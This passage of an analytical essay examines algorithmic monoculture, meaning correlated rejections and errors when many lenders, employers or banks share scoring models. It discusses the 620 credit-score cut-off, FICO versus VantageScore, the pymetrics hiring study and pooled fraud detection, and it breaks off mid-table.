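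Their data covered more than a million securitized home-purchase loans made from 2001 to 2006 in the subprime market, which served riskier borrowers. Among loans for which the lender had collected little or no proof of income, there were on average about 110% more just above 620 than just below, with yearly figures ranging from 73% to 193%. The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often than those just below, although their borrowers had slightly better scores. The average default rate within two years was 5%, and the rate for loans just above 620 was 10–25% higher than that, or roughly half a percentage point to one point. Keys and colleagues also examined the lending rules of several of the 50 largest subprime lenders and found that nearly all of these lenders used 620 as a cut-off.

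They argue that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers who scored above 620, a cut-off investors had adopted from the guidelines of Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae. A lender who expects to sell a loan has little reason to spend time on facts the investor will never see, such as how secure the borrower's job is. As evidence, they found that the jump in the number of loans shrank while Georgia and New Jersey strictly enforced new laws against predatory lending, which made loans harder to securitize, and returned quickly when the states relaxed the laws.

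Bubb and Kaufman object that a dataset of securitized loans can't show whether a loan at 620 was more likely to be sold than one at 619. They trace the cut-off to instructions that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gave directly to lenders. In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders asking for a basic review of applicants above 660, a comprehensive review of those between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one of those below 620. Fannie Mae set similar tiers. Lenders who sold loans to the two companies were contractually required to follow the guidelines, and the companies also built the cut-offs into the underwriting software they distributed, which most mortgage lenders used. An applicant with 620 was therefore noticeably more likely to get an automatic "approve" than one with 619, who was more likely to be referred to a human underwriter.

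To test this, they used data that also included loans the lenders had kept. For loans made from 2003 to 2007 and small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, they measured what changed at each cut-off:

| Cut-off | Default rate near the cut-off | Jump in default rate | Change in share of loans sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 23.2% | +3.3 points | −0.6 points |
| 660 | 15.3% | +2.1 points | −0.2 points |

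Defaults jumped although the share of loans sold barely moved, so easier selling doesn't seem to explain the jump. The cut-off also appeared in loans too large for the two companies to buy. The sample had 1,530 such loans at a score of 619 and 3,238 at 620. The software is a likely reason, since lenders used it for these loans too.

Keys, Seru and Vig continued the dispute in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012). They used data that included loans held by banks and argued that securitization did affect screening of subprime loans with little documentation. Bubb and Kaufman's evidence on where the cut-off came from seems stronger because it includes the letters, the contracts and the software. The disagreement over lax screening matters less for a configurability mandate, since on either account lenders used 620 because of what loan buyers wanted.

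### Why lenders did not spread out

Bubb and Kaufman's own model shows why lenders would otherwise have had different cut-offs. Suppose that investigating an applicant costs c for every dollar lent and exposes a future defaulter with probability s. If a share x of people with a given score would repay, and the rest would repay nothing, then investigating saves (1 − x)s per dollar on average. It is worth the cost when

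(1 − x)s > c, or x < 1 − c/s

If s is 20%, a lender with costs of 0.5% should investigate everyone whose chance of repaying is below 97.5%, while a lender with costs of 1.5% should investigate only those below 92.5%. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac nevertheless set the same cut-offs for every lender, probably because tailoring them to each one would have cost too much.

Competition also pushed the two buyers toward the same tiers. Bubb and Kaufman recount that when Freddie Mac adopted its tiers, Fannie Mae began receiving loans that Freddie Mac had rejected, and it soon adopted the same tiers. A lender with an unusually lenient cut-off faces a similar problem, because its applicants include people whom other lenders have investigated and refused. If those lenders learned something that doesn't appear in the score, the lenient lender will lose more money than the scores predict. Requiring lenders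 to use different cut-offs would force some of them into this position.

So 620 is poor evidence that lenders converge when they are really free to choose, and much better evidence that this freedom has little effect when the loan buyers all have the same rules. If a law told mortgage lenders to set their own cut-offs but applied only to them, a lender could announce a cut-off of 600. Its contract would still require a detailed review of an applicant with 610, and its software would still be more likely to refer that applicant to an underwriter. The lender could avoid this only by keeping the loan or finding another buyer. To change the outcome, the law would also have to cover the buyers, for instance by requiring Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to use different tiers.

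Bubb and Kaufman regard the common cut-offs as a success because they show that large mortgage buyers could make lenders screen more carefully. The two companies had far more data on mortgage performance than any single lender, and a rule requiring them to use different cut-offs would waste some of that knowledge.

Lenders could still approve a loan to someone with a score below 620 after a closer look, and both companies continued to buy such loans. The studies show that lenders gave extra scrutiny to the same people and made far fewer loans just below 620, but not how many of those people were refused by every lender.

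### Different thresholds for different borrowers

Lenders can also vary the cut-off between groups of borrowers, which reduces some shared mistakes without making lenders any less alike. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, 2022), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, studies this for low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods. It focuses on the true positive rate, which is the share of good borrowers (those who would repay) whom the model correctly identifies. Suppose a single cut-off approves 80% of good borrowers in richer areas but only 60% in poorer ones. A lower cut-off for the poorer areas can raise their rate to 80% too.

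The lower cut-off also lets in more people who will default. *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* acknowledges in its 2022 abstract that this can reduce lenders' profits and hurt the borrowers, who end up with debts they can't pay. In the paper's revised version, the gains from a more accurate machine-learning model outweigh the cost to lenders. But a lender could have all of that gain by adopting the better model and keeping a single cut-off, so separate cut-offs still cost it money by comparison. Meursault and colleagues suggest trying separate cut-offs in special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who have had trouble getting credit.

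If all ten of Ana's lenders lowered their cut-off for people with short credit files, all ten might approve her, and their decisions would be as correlated as before. If a score is known to underrate a particular group, correcting for that is a more direct remedy than requiring lenders to differ. Such a requirement makes more sense for mistakes nobody has identified yet, though varying cut-offs is a weak way to deal with those.

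### Is it fair to have different cut-offs?

If lenders must use different cut-offs, two people with the same score and the same finances can get different answers because they went to different lenders. The differences could also hide discrimination. A lender could pick a high cut-off because few people from some group reach it, then say the law required its cut-off to differ from other lenders'.

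US law forbids discrimination in lending, but Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, found that regulators had not issued new guidance on how credit models should use the fairness methods computer scientists have developed. Two lenders with different cut-offs, say 640 and 600, don't necessarily treat their own applicants unequally, since each can apply one cut-off to all of them. Separate cut-offs for different neighbourhoods are harder to defend as equal treatment, because a single lender can then give two people with the same score different answers.

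Jain and colleagues give a broader reply, based on their concern about severe bottlenecks, which are single tests that a person has to pass to reach many opportunities. A cut-off that every lender uses is such a test. It treats people with equal scores equally, but someone refused because of a wrong score gains nothing from every other lender refusing them too. If cut-offs vary, another lender might accept that person.

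This reply is convincing only if people can apply to several lenders. Suppose most people borrow near home, and the lenders in one district all require a score of 660 while those in another all require 620. A person with a score of 640 would get a loan only in the second district, even though every lender could pass an audit of its own decisions. If the districts differ in their ethnic make-up, the result is a discriminatory pattern that no single lender caused, and a regulator would have to compare decisions across lenders to see it.

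Checking for hidden discrimination would also take more work. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* explains that fairness measures change with the cut-off. The score's maker therefore can't test the score once for all lenders. Suppose 80% of one group and 70% of another clear a cut-off of 620, while 50% and 25% clear 700. The same score looks tolerable at a lender that uses 620 and bad at one that uses 700. Each lender would have to test and justify its own cut-off.

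The objection is strongest against differences whose only purpose is to be different. US lenders have to give the people they refuse the main reasons for the decision. An applicant can do something about a reason such as "your income is too low for this loan". But if a lender raised its cut-off from 620 to 640 only to comply with the requirement, it would have to tell applicants who scored between the two that it refused them because it had to use a different number from another lender, which they can do nothing about.

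### A choice of two scores

The United States is now changing the score itself. Until recently, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only Classic FICO, an older version of the FICO score. *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (Once, 2026) reports that a pilot of a competing score, VantageScore 4.0, began on 1 May 2026 with a limit of 50 lenders. On 4 September, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, opened it to all lenders. VantageScore's share of securitized mortgages rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October, by its own figures (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*).

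A newer model, FICO 10T, is due to follow. *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) lists a pilot in December 2027, a limited rollout in April 2028 and general use in September 2028. Classic FICO retires at that point, according to *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026). These dates are targets and may change.

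The regulator wants competition and lower prices and does not list correlated failure among its reasons, but this is the closest thing in consumer credit to a rule that lets users of a shared model choose another one. For some borrowers the choice matters a lot. In a September interview that Once quotes, an executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender, described people with a FICO score of around 642 and a VantageScore of 708. By contrast, one loan originator said that people with long credit histories tend to score lower on VantageScore. VantageScore can also score about 33 million more adults than either FICO model. The old system produced a shared failure for these adults, because no lender could get a score for them.

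The loan buyers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, still have uniform rules. They charge fees that depend on the borrower's score, and Rodriguez reports that they use the same fee table for both scoring models. A lender can change which model produces the score, but a score of 708 leads to the same fee with either model.

The same table also gives lenders a reason to prefer whichever score is higher. If they may check both and submit the better one, the buyer will receive scores that are too high on average. Suppose both scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of σ points, and the errors have a correlation of r. The higher of the two then overstates the borrower's quality by an average of

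σ√((1 − r)/π)

With σ at 30 points and r at 0.7, this comes to about 9 points. The overstatement grows as the correlation falls. Less correlated scores help a borrower whom one model misjudges, but they also let more bad risks through, and the buyer bears those losses unless it adjusts its fees.

The regulator's original plan avoided this. According to the ABA Banking Journal, lenders would have had to deliver both new scores with every loan. Buyers would have seen every disagreement between the models, but all lenders would have had the same two scores. Under the present policy, lenders can use different scores, although it is too early to tell whether they will. *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag* (Finkelstein, 2026) found in August that early use was concentrated in United Wholesale Mortgage and Rocket. If the large lenders all come to prefer VantageScore, the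 market will have replaced one shared model with another.

### Would the two scores fail independently?

FICO and VantageScore almost certainly do not fail independently, because both read the files of the same three bureaus. The bureaus also jointly own the company behind VantageScore. If a bureau adds a stranger's unpaid debt to someone's file, both scores are likely to fall. A change in how lenders use the files can also move both scores at once. Finkelstein (2026) reports, in *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*, that the regulator is considering whether to let lenders use reports from two bureaus instead of three, and that Bank of America Securities expects this to raise consumers' scores under either model.

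The new pair, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, may be more alike than the present one. Both use rent payments where the files include them, and both track how a person's debts change over time, whereas Classic FICO relies on a single snapshot. Better inputs should make both scores more accurate, but they also remove one difference between the models.

Even so, a different model can correct some mistakes. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) compared a widely used credit score with the authors' own machine-learning model and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. The machine-learning model did better for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor-quality data better. Some errors evidently come from the method, and a second score might avoid those. Research on model multiplicity, such as *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*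 (2019), also supports this.

Configuring scores differently may help people with short credit files least, although they need the help most. Suppose 30% of people with long files and 30% of people with short ones fail each of two scores. A long file contains more information that the two models can weigh differently, so perhaps only 15% of that group fail both. A short file may contain just one credit card and one late payment, and both models will count the late payment against the person, so perhaps 25% of that group fail both. An audit of either score alone would find no difference in refusal rates between the groups. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that inequality between groups can increase when rankings are more strongly correlated for one group than for another.

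No known study measures how often different lenders' models refuse the same people, or how strongly the errors of FICO and VantageScore are correlated. The example of 642 and 708 shows that the two scores can differ widely, but not which was right, and it comes from a lender that promotes VantageScore.

Researchers could soon fill part of this gap. In July 2026 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released historical scores from both new models for loans from about 2013 to 2025 (Furlan Nunes, 2026, *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*). Researchers could count the borrowers who defaulted although both models had rated them safe, and compare that number with the number expected if the models' errors were independent. The comparison would help assess the risk that many lenders lose money together. It would be almost no use for measuring systemic rejection, because the data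 include only loans that lenders made and the two companies bought, which excludes applicants like Ana, whom every lender refused.

Measuring systemic rejection in lending would require many lenders' decisions about the same applicants, and no known dataset contains them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) uses data of this kind for job applicants, and describes its dataset as the first to show real algorithmic outcomes for one person across several employers.

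## Hiring: one vendor, a separate model for each employer

pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers, trained separate models for its clients. Its records are the closest thing known to a test of what happens when many users of one vendor's system have different weights. The test is imperfect, because no law made the employers differ and they were hiring for different jobs.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, published in May 2026, Rishi Bommasani, Sarah Bana, Kathleen Creel, Dan Jurafsky and Percy Liang analysed about 4.2 million job applications. Some 3.4 million people had submitted them for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Four of the five researchers had worked on the 2022 paper that introduced the component-sharing hypothesis. With these records, the team could test it on real decisions.

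### What the employers shared

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as planning, altruism and processing speed. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the researchers, describes one game that uses balloon popping to measure risk tolerance.

pymetrics then trained a classifier, a model that sorts people into two groups. Its positive examples were the game records of at least 50 people who already did the job at that employer. Its negative examples were random profiles from pymetrics' own database. The classifier learned to tell the two apart, then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. An employer shaped its model mainly by choosing which employees to use as examples.

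| Part of the system | How far employers differed |
|---|---|
| Games | 12 were the same for every position |
| Applicant's game record | One record, which pymetrics reused for 330 days |
| Negative examples | Random profiles from one database |
| Positive examples | Each employer chose its own employees |
| Weights | Mostly separate, but 42 models served more than one employer |
| Threshold | 0.5 throughout the analysis, though some clients sorted applicants into three or five tiers |

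If a phone call interrupts someone during the balloon game and spoils the result, pymetrics still uses that result for every application the person makes in the next 330 days. Every model that gives the game any weight then uses the same inaccurate result, whichever employees the employer picked as examples, just as lenders that use the same credit bureau file all receive any error in it.

The 42 reused models, out of about 555, gave an applicant exactly the same score at different companies. 142 pairs of employers had at least one model in common. A law requiring a separate model for each employer would need a way to detect reuse, which should be easy for an auditor with access to the vendor's records and nearly impossible for anyone else.

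### How often every application failed

For the average position, the models recommended 58% of applicants. The researchers count the other 42% as rejections. They don't know what each employer finally decided, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, and recruiters were unlikely to look at people the model hadn't recommended.

The rate expected by chance is again a product of rejection rates. But people applied to different positions, so the researchers work out the product for each person and average it over everyone who sent the same number of applications:

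baseline = average over applicants of (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ)

where s₁ is the share of applicants whom the first position's model recommends, and so on.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position independently rejected 42% of applicants, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. For every number of applications, the observed rate of getting no recommendation was above the researchers' more exact baseline.

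The 4% is about 21 people, since only 522 sent exactly ten applications. The figure for four applications is much more reliable because it covers 35,712 people.

Both figures may overstate how much different models agree. The 1,746 positions used far fewer models, so some people were probably assessed by the same model twice, for instance when they applied for two similar jobs at one company. People also tend to stop applying once they find work, so those who reach a tenth application will include unusually many who have had a run of rejections, even if employers decide independently.

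A simulation avoids both problems. Because pymetrics' models always give the same score for the same game record, the researchers could test what would have happened if people had applied for other jobs. They had pymetrics score 1,000 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models and got results for 939 applicants. Nobody failed every model, and the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations, or about 11%. If the models had been independent and had each recommended about half of the applicants, even the least successful applicant would have had more than 200.

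Nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also tried a more realistic version. They limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with that person's actual models, which left an average of 145 per person, and drew from those at random. The share of people who failed every model fell below 0.1% after 25 applications; it would have taken 10 if the models were independent. Each extra application removed roughly a quarter of the people who still had no recommendation, whereas independent models would have removed about half. The figure of 25 is a little sensitive to individual results, because 0.1% of 939 people is about one person.

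### How much did customisation help?

If all the employers had used one model with one threshold, around 42% of people would have failed everywhere, however many applications they made. With separate models, that share kept falling as people applied to more employers. The study can't measure how much of the difference came from customisation, because it has no group of employers who used an uncustomised model.

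The 42% is also a poor stand-in for such a group. Without customisation, a vendor would probably sell a separate model for each occupation, such as warehouse worker or financial analyst. Some of the variety in the pymetrics data must therefore come from differences between jobs, which a configurability mandate would not increase. The mandate would matter most for employers competing to fill the same kind of job. Two banks that each pick 50 successful analysts as examples may well end up with similar models.

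pymetrics could have tested this quite cheaply. It could have pooled the employees of all its clients in one occupation, trained a single generic model on them, and scored the same applicants with the generic model and the separate ones. The difference in how many people failed everywhere would have been the effect of customisation.

### Shared models or real differences between applicants?

The excess over chance also need not come from the shared vendor. The researchers' main evidence that it does is a comparison with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent about 83,000 applications with invented résumés to 108 large US companies and recorded which applicants the companies contacted. Some of the companies may have used screening algorithms, but probably not all from one vendor.

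No invented person applied everywhere with an identical résumé. The researchers therefore treated résumés as one applicant if they had the same name and the same values for the traits the experiment was testing, such as race, gender and age. Failures then came out close to what independence predicts:

| Applications | Heard from no employer | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
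| 10 | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 15 | 1.9% | 1.6% |

For every number of applications, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In their own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers infer from the contrast with pymetrics that "market concentration matters".

However, Kline and his co-authors designed their résumés to be equally appealing apart from the traits they were testing, so employers had few real differences between applicants to agree about. Real applicants do differ, and Eckhardt and Lee's result about software applies to them too. When some cases are harder than others, separate judges fail together more often than they would by chance.

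Suppose half of all applicants are strong and have a 20% chance of rejection at any employer, while the other half are weak and have a 64% chance. The average rejection rate is 42%, as at pymetrics. If four recruiters judge each applicant independently, 8.5% of applicants are rejected by all four ((0.20⁴ + 0.64⁴) / 2). That is most of the way from the 3% expected by chance to the 10% in the pymetrics data. For ten applications, the example gives only 0.6%, well short of 4%, but a small group of very weak applicants could make up the rest.

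The comparison can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of real differences between people. The researchers acknowledge that they have no outside measure of applicants' quality, or of how well the models pick good employees. Some of the people who failed everywhere may have been unsuited to all the jobs, in which case their systemic rejection would not be a correlated failure. The two datasets also differ in other ways, since the invented applicants sought entry-level jobs in the United States, while pymetrics screened people around the world for jobs up to director. Bana told Smith that there is "no causal evidence in our paper".

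She advises employers to let a random group of applicants past the screen and see how they do, which would help fill the gap. If several clients of one vendor did this, researchers could check whether the models make mistakes about the same people, not just whether they reject the same people.

### Bias that a pooled audit misses

US regulators may investigate a selection method if it picks members of one group less than 80% as often as members of the most successful group, and the gap is statistically significant. Across all its clients combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 80% threshold.

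The researchers then applied the test to each position separately. About 11% of positions failed it for Black applicants and 5% for Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants' applications. A pooled audit can miss this, because a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs can offset one that disfavours it for finance jobs.

pymetrics did try to remove bias from each model. Bana's guess, in the interview with Smith, is that the games pick up behaviour that goes along with race. She adds that each firm's current employees, who served as the examples, were probably not very diverse to begin with. Those employees were the part of the system that employers customised. A mandate that encouraged this kind of customisation could therefore build each employer's past hiring into its model, and somebody would have to audit every model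 separately to find out.

### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan's argument that separate algorithms change who goes without a job, but not how many people do, rests on three premises:

1. What matters to applicants is whether they get a job, and passing a screen is worth little without one.
2. The number of jobs doesn't depend on which algorithms employers use.
3. Employers fill all their jobs, and each person takes only one.

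If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one either way. An applicant rejected by one employer also won't necessarily be rejected by the next, even if both use the same ranking. Once the first employer hires the top candidate, the runner-up is the highest-ranked candidate left for the second.

One might reply that a single algorithm can put someone in the bottom ten by mistake, while 90 different algorithms are very unlikely to all make that mistake. Hedden and Raghavan answer that people don't have to be near the bottom to miss out when employers use different algorithms. Someone whom all 90 algorithms rank second gets nothing if each employer has a different favourite.

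Hedden and Raghavan give a similar answer to the worry that a shared model would leave the same people jobless year after year. Suppose two firms are each hiring one person. The first ranks three candidates A, B, C and the second ranks them C, B, A, so B misses out. If both rankings reverse the next year, B misses out again. This shows that different models can keep excluding the same person, but not that they usually do. They also expect any decent algorithm to respond to new qualifications and recent work. But the pymetrics models used only game records, which stayed fixed for 330 days, so a new qualification could not have changed anyone's score during that time.

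Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, show how a market cancels out the extra chances that different models seem to offer. In their model, each applicant has a true value v, and employers see this value plus some random error. If the employers share an algorithm, they all see the same error X. If they don't, each sees its own error. The applicant gets a job when

shared algorithm: v + X > P

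separate algorithms: v + max(X₁, …, Xₘ) > P′

Here m is the number of employers, P is the score applicants have to beat when employers share an algorithm, and P′ is the score they have to beat when each employer has its own. With separate algorithms, an applicant needs only one good score out of m. But there are no more jobs than before, so P′ has to be higher than P.

Suppose five employers together have jobs for 58% of applicants. With one shared score, they can set the threshold so that 58% pass. With five unrelated scores and the same threshold, nearly 99% would pass at least one, which is more than the employers could hire. They would have to raise the threshold until each passed only 16% of applicants.

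Separate models do change who gets the jobs, often for the better. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of employers grows, separate algorithms fill the jobs with almost exactly the best applicants, if the errors are independent and very large errors are rare enough. A single algorithm keeps overlooking some good applicants however many employers use it. The case for a mandate in hiring is therefore that it could shift jobs from weaker applicants to good ones whom the shared model misjudges.

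The gain would be smaller for models like pymetrics', which use the same game records, so their errors are not independent. Peng and Garg also simulated markets with models trained on US census data, each using a different pair of facts about people. With data from Texas, a market using all five models picked better applicants than a market using any one of them alone in 47 of 50 trials. With data from California, it did so in only 19.

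Separate models also have drawbacks for applicants. In Peng and Garg's model, everyone who gets a job under a shared algorithm gets it at their favourite employer, because all the employers want them. With separate algorithms, many get a lower choice. Sending more applications also starts to help, which favours people who can afford to send many. In US college admissions, students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

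### The chance that a person will read the application

Kathleen Creel rejects the first premise. In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan quote, she argues that an applicant has a chance at a job only if the algorithm's score "guarantees that the candidate will receive human consideration". By this standard, screening can deny an applicant an important opportunity, whoever eventually gets the job. This may affect many applicants, since companies that screen résumés by machine typically discard 90–95% of them before anyone reads the rest, according to Stanford Ethics in Society's *Outgoing Postdoc Spotlight*.

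Even when the number of jobs is fixed, using different models can increase the number of applicants whose applications a person reads. Suppose ten employers each have one job, and each reads the ten highest-scoring applications out of the same 100. If they share a model, they all read the same ten, and nobody reads the other 90. If their scores are independent, about 65 applications are read by at least one employer. The employers do the same amount of reading and hire ten people either way.

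This difference is central to Creel's moral argument. She holds that people shut out by a system could reasonably object to it if a cheap alternative would shut out fewer people, but not if it would only shut out different ones. If the number of jobs is fixed, using different models can't reduce the number of people who go without a job, but it can reduce the number who are never considered by a human. Creel herself would prefer each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

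Hedden and Raghavan reply that a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can bring confidence and practice, but think passing the screen is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. This seems right if the human reader only confirms the model's ranking, but a reader who notices something the model missed can change who gets hired. Hedden and Raghavan leave this out because they study hiring by algorithm alone.

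The pymetrics data don't show how many people had their applications read by a human. The average position had about 1,400 recommended applicants, and it's hard to believe that recruiters read all of their applications carefully. Some clients also had a "highly recommend" tier. If they looked only at that tier, the share of people whom no employer considered was higher than the study's figures for systemic rejection.

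### Where the number of places can change

The second and third premises can fail even in hiring. If employers with the same ranking all pursue the same few people, some searches end with nobody hired. Hedden and Raghavan mention this as a small caveat. Where this happens, employers could fill more jobs by using more varied models.

Lending is less like hiring than they think. They reason that lenders have a fixed amount of money to lend and that a person can usually take out only one mortgage on a house. But a mortgage lender that sells its loans gets its money back and can lend it again, and other lenders can borrow more when they see good customers. Lending does become more like hiring in a credit crunch, when lenders can't raise money, and different models would then mostly change who gets the loans.

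Hedden and Raghavan make an exception for film awards. Every ceremony can give its prize to the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize. Decisions to block a payment or remove a post work the same way. A bank has no fixed number of payments to block, so if it stops blocking an honest customer's payment, it doesn't have to block another honest customer's instead.

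## Fraud and threat detection: local settings against a shared adversary

Fraud detection differs from lending and hiring because criminals study the checks and change their methods to get past them. Differences between institutions can help Ana, the loan applicant with the short credit file, because she needs only one lender to judge her correctly, but they can also help a criminal, who needs only one bank to make a mistake.

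### How a pooled fraud model works

A single bank sees few examples of any one kind of fraud. Many banks and shops therefore send their payment records to a shared pool, and later mark which payments turned out to be fraudulent. The pool's operator trains a model on these records that gives each new payment a risk score. Each user decides what to do with the score. A bank might approve payments below one threshold, block those above another, and ask for more proof of identity for those in between.

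FICO, the credit-scoring company, runs a pool of this kind for its fraud product, Falcon, with data from more than 9,000 institutions. Users can run the pooled model, a custom model or another company's model, and add their own rules. The card networks Visa and Mastercard also sell fraud scores, and Visa (2024) has tried one on transfers between UK bank accounts, applying it after the banks' own checks.

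Radar, the fraud product of the online payment processor Stripe, scores each payment from 0 to 100. According to Stripe's *Supported attributes*, elevated risk starts at 65 by default and highest risk at 75, but a business can move both thresholds. On some plans, it can also write rules. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* gives the example of allowing every payment from the business's own call centre. Such a rule uses something the business knows about itself, so it can correct a scoring mistake that no threshold could.

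A business that doesn't want to choose its own blocking threshold can pick one of three presets, which range from maximum protection to maximum revenue. Stripe then manages the threshold automatically, according to its *Radar risk settings*. If a law only required users to change a setting, choosing a preset would comply, even though Stripe would still be setting the threshold.

### When criminals can choose the bank

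Suppose ten banks share a fraud model and all block payments that score above 75. A criminal finds a method that scores 70 and tries it at one bank with a small payment. If it works there, it will work at the other nine.

Separate models would prevent this, but they have a drawback. Let p be the chance that a new method gets past any given bank, and N the number of banks. The chance that the method works at one bank or more is

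shared model and threshold: p

independent models: 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a fraud method has a 5% chance (p) of working at any given bank, and there are ten banks, the chance that it works at one or more of them is 5% with a shared model and about 40% with independent ones. The average number of banks where it works is 0.5 either way. With a shared model, one method in twenty works at all ten banks and the rest work at none, while with independent models most methods work at no bank or at one.

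Which arrangement is worse depends on whether criminals can choose which bank to target. A thief who has bought 1,000 stolen card numbers, spread evenly over the ten banks, can't choose which bank checks each card. Average losses are then the same under both arrangements, but with the shared model every bank has its losses at the same time, so a configurability mandate could help. If criminals can instead take all their business to any bank that fails to detect their method, requiring banks to differ makes fraud much worse, because 40% of methods succeed rather than 5%. Most real cases probably lie in between, since an account that suddenly receives huge sums attracts attention and one bank can't absorb everything.

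Different thresholds on a shared score make the weakest bank easier for criminals to find than different models do. With independent models, which banks are weak depends on the fraud method, so criminals have to search again for each new method. If the banks share a score and spread their thresholds from 60 to 90, the bank at 90 is the weakest against every method, so criminals have to find it only once.

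### Scam payments in the UK

UK data on *authorised push payment* (APP) scams give some idea of how much fraud moves to lenient firms. In these scams, a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The criminal usually can't choose the victim's bank, but can choose where to open the account that receives the money. If criminals look for lenient firms, the payments should be more concentrated among the firms that receive them than among the firms that send them.

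That is roughly what Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned this study of a rule it introduced in October 2024, which requires payment firms to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's firm and the receiving firm split the cost equally. Before the rule, receiving firms generally paid nothing.

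| Scam value as a share of payments | Scams received | Scams sent |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with the highest rates, compared with the lowest, before the rule | 25 to 40 times | 12 to 14 times |
| Change at the five firms with the highest rates | −52% to −94% | −43% to −88% |
| Change at the five firms with the lowest rates | −23% at best, and no fall at some | −36% to +64% |

The PSR's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) names the firms. In the months before the rule, scams made up £3,132 of every £1 million that customers of Prepay Technologies received, compared with £67 at NatWest's group. Smaller firms received 34% of the scam money but handled 19% of consumer payments by value. The gap was wider by number of payments, with smaller firms receiving 48% of the scam payments and handling 10% of consumer payments.

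These figures show where the money went but don't explain why. A high rate could come from a lenient threshold, weak checks on new customers, or a business that attracts riskier payments. At one small firm, Guavapay, nearly 11% of incoming payments were scams, and another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, ordered it to stop taking on customers. A lenient threshold alone seems unlikely to explain that rate.

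After the rule took effect, the firms with the worst records cut their scam rates the most. They also had the most to lose from sharing the cost of refunds. Some of this may be chance, because firms with unusually high rates in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next. But the total value of scams also fell by about 21% from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year, which wouldn't have happened if the cuts were only chance of that sort or if criminals had simply moved from the worst firms to the others.

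The rule made firms' results more alike by giving the weakest ones a reason to catch up, without telling them which settings to use. One firm told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in its fraud controls, which included new machine-learning models and the ability to hold risky payments. A requirement to keep thresholds different would have worked against this, since some firm would always have had to be the most lenient. Frontier had no comparison group of firms outside the rule, so it could not say exactly how much of the fall the rule caused.

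Some of the fraud probably moved outside the system that the rule covers. Losses from scam payments to other countries, for which firms owe no refund, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the increase offsets more than half of the £73 million. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already rising before the rule, and the £73 million figure takes most of them into account. Most of the people Frontier interviewed thought criminals were changing their tactics, and the PSR agrees. Removing the differences between banks therefore still leaves a most lenient route, which may be a different kind of payment.

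### What banks lose if they stop sharing

Giving each bank a model trained only on its own data would make the banks' mistakes differ more, but each bank would also miss frauds that others have already seen. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, estimated the loss for five simulated banks. Each bank had 200,000 artificial payments, about 0.5% to 0.6% of them fraudulent, and saw a different mix of fraud types. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged payments that are really fraudulent) and recall (the share of frauds that the model flags):

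F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Models trained at one bank averaged 0.643, and a model trained on all the data in one place reached 0.925. The researchers also tried *federated learning*, in which each bank trains a copy of the model on its own data, a central server averages the weights, and every bank starts the next round from the average. Federated learning reached 0.903, nearly as good as full pooling, without the banks exchanging payment records. Banks scored above 0.94 on fraud types missing from their own data.

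*Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, found a smaller benefit. It simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and hid 2,000 money-laundering schemes among them. Each bank could see everything about its own customers, while the payment system's operator could see only basic payment details, but across all eight banks. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest. The banks found 44% of the criminal accounts on their own and 49% when they also used the operator's risk score.

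| | Without sharing | With sharing | Lost by not sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues, federated model (F1) | 0.643 | 0.903 | 29% |
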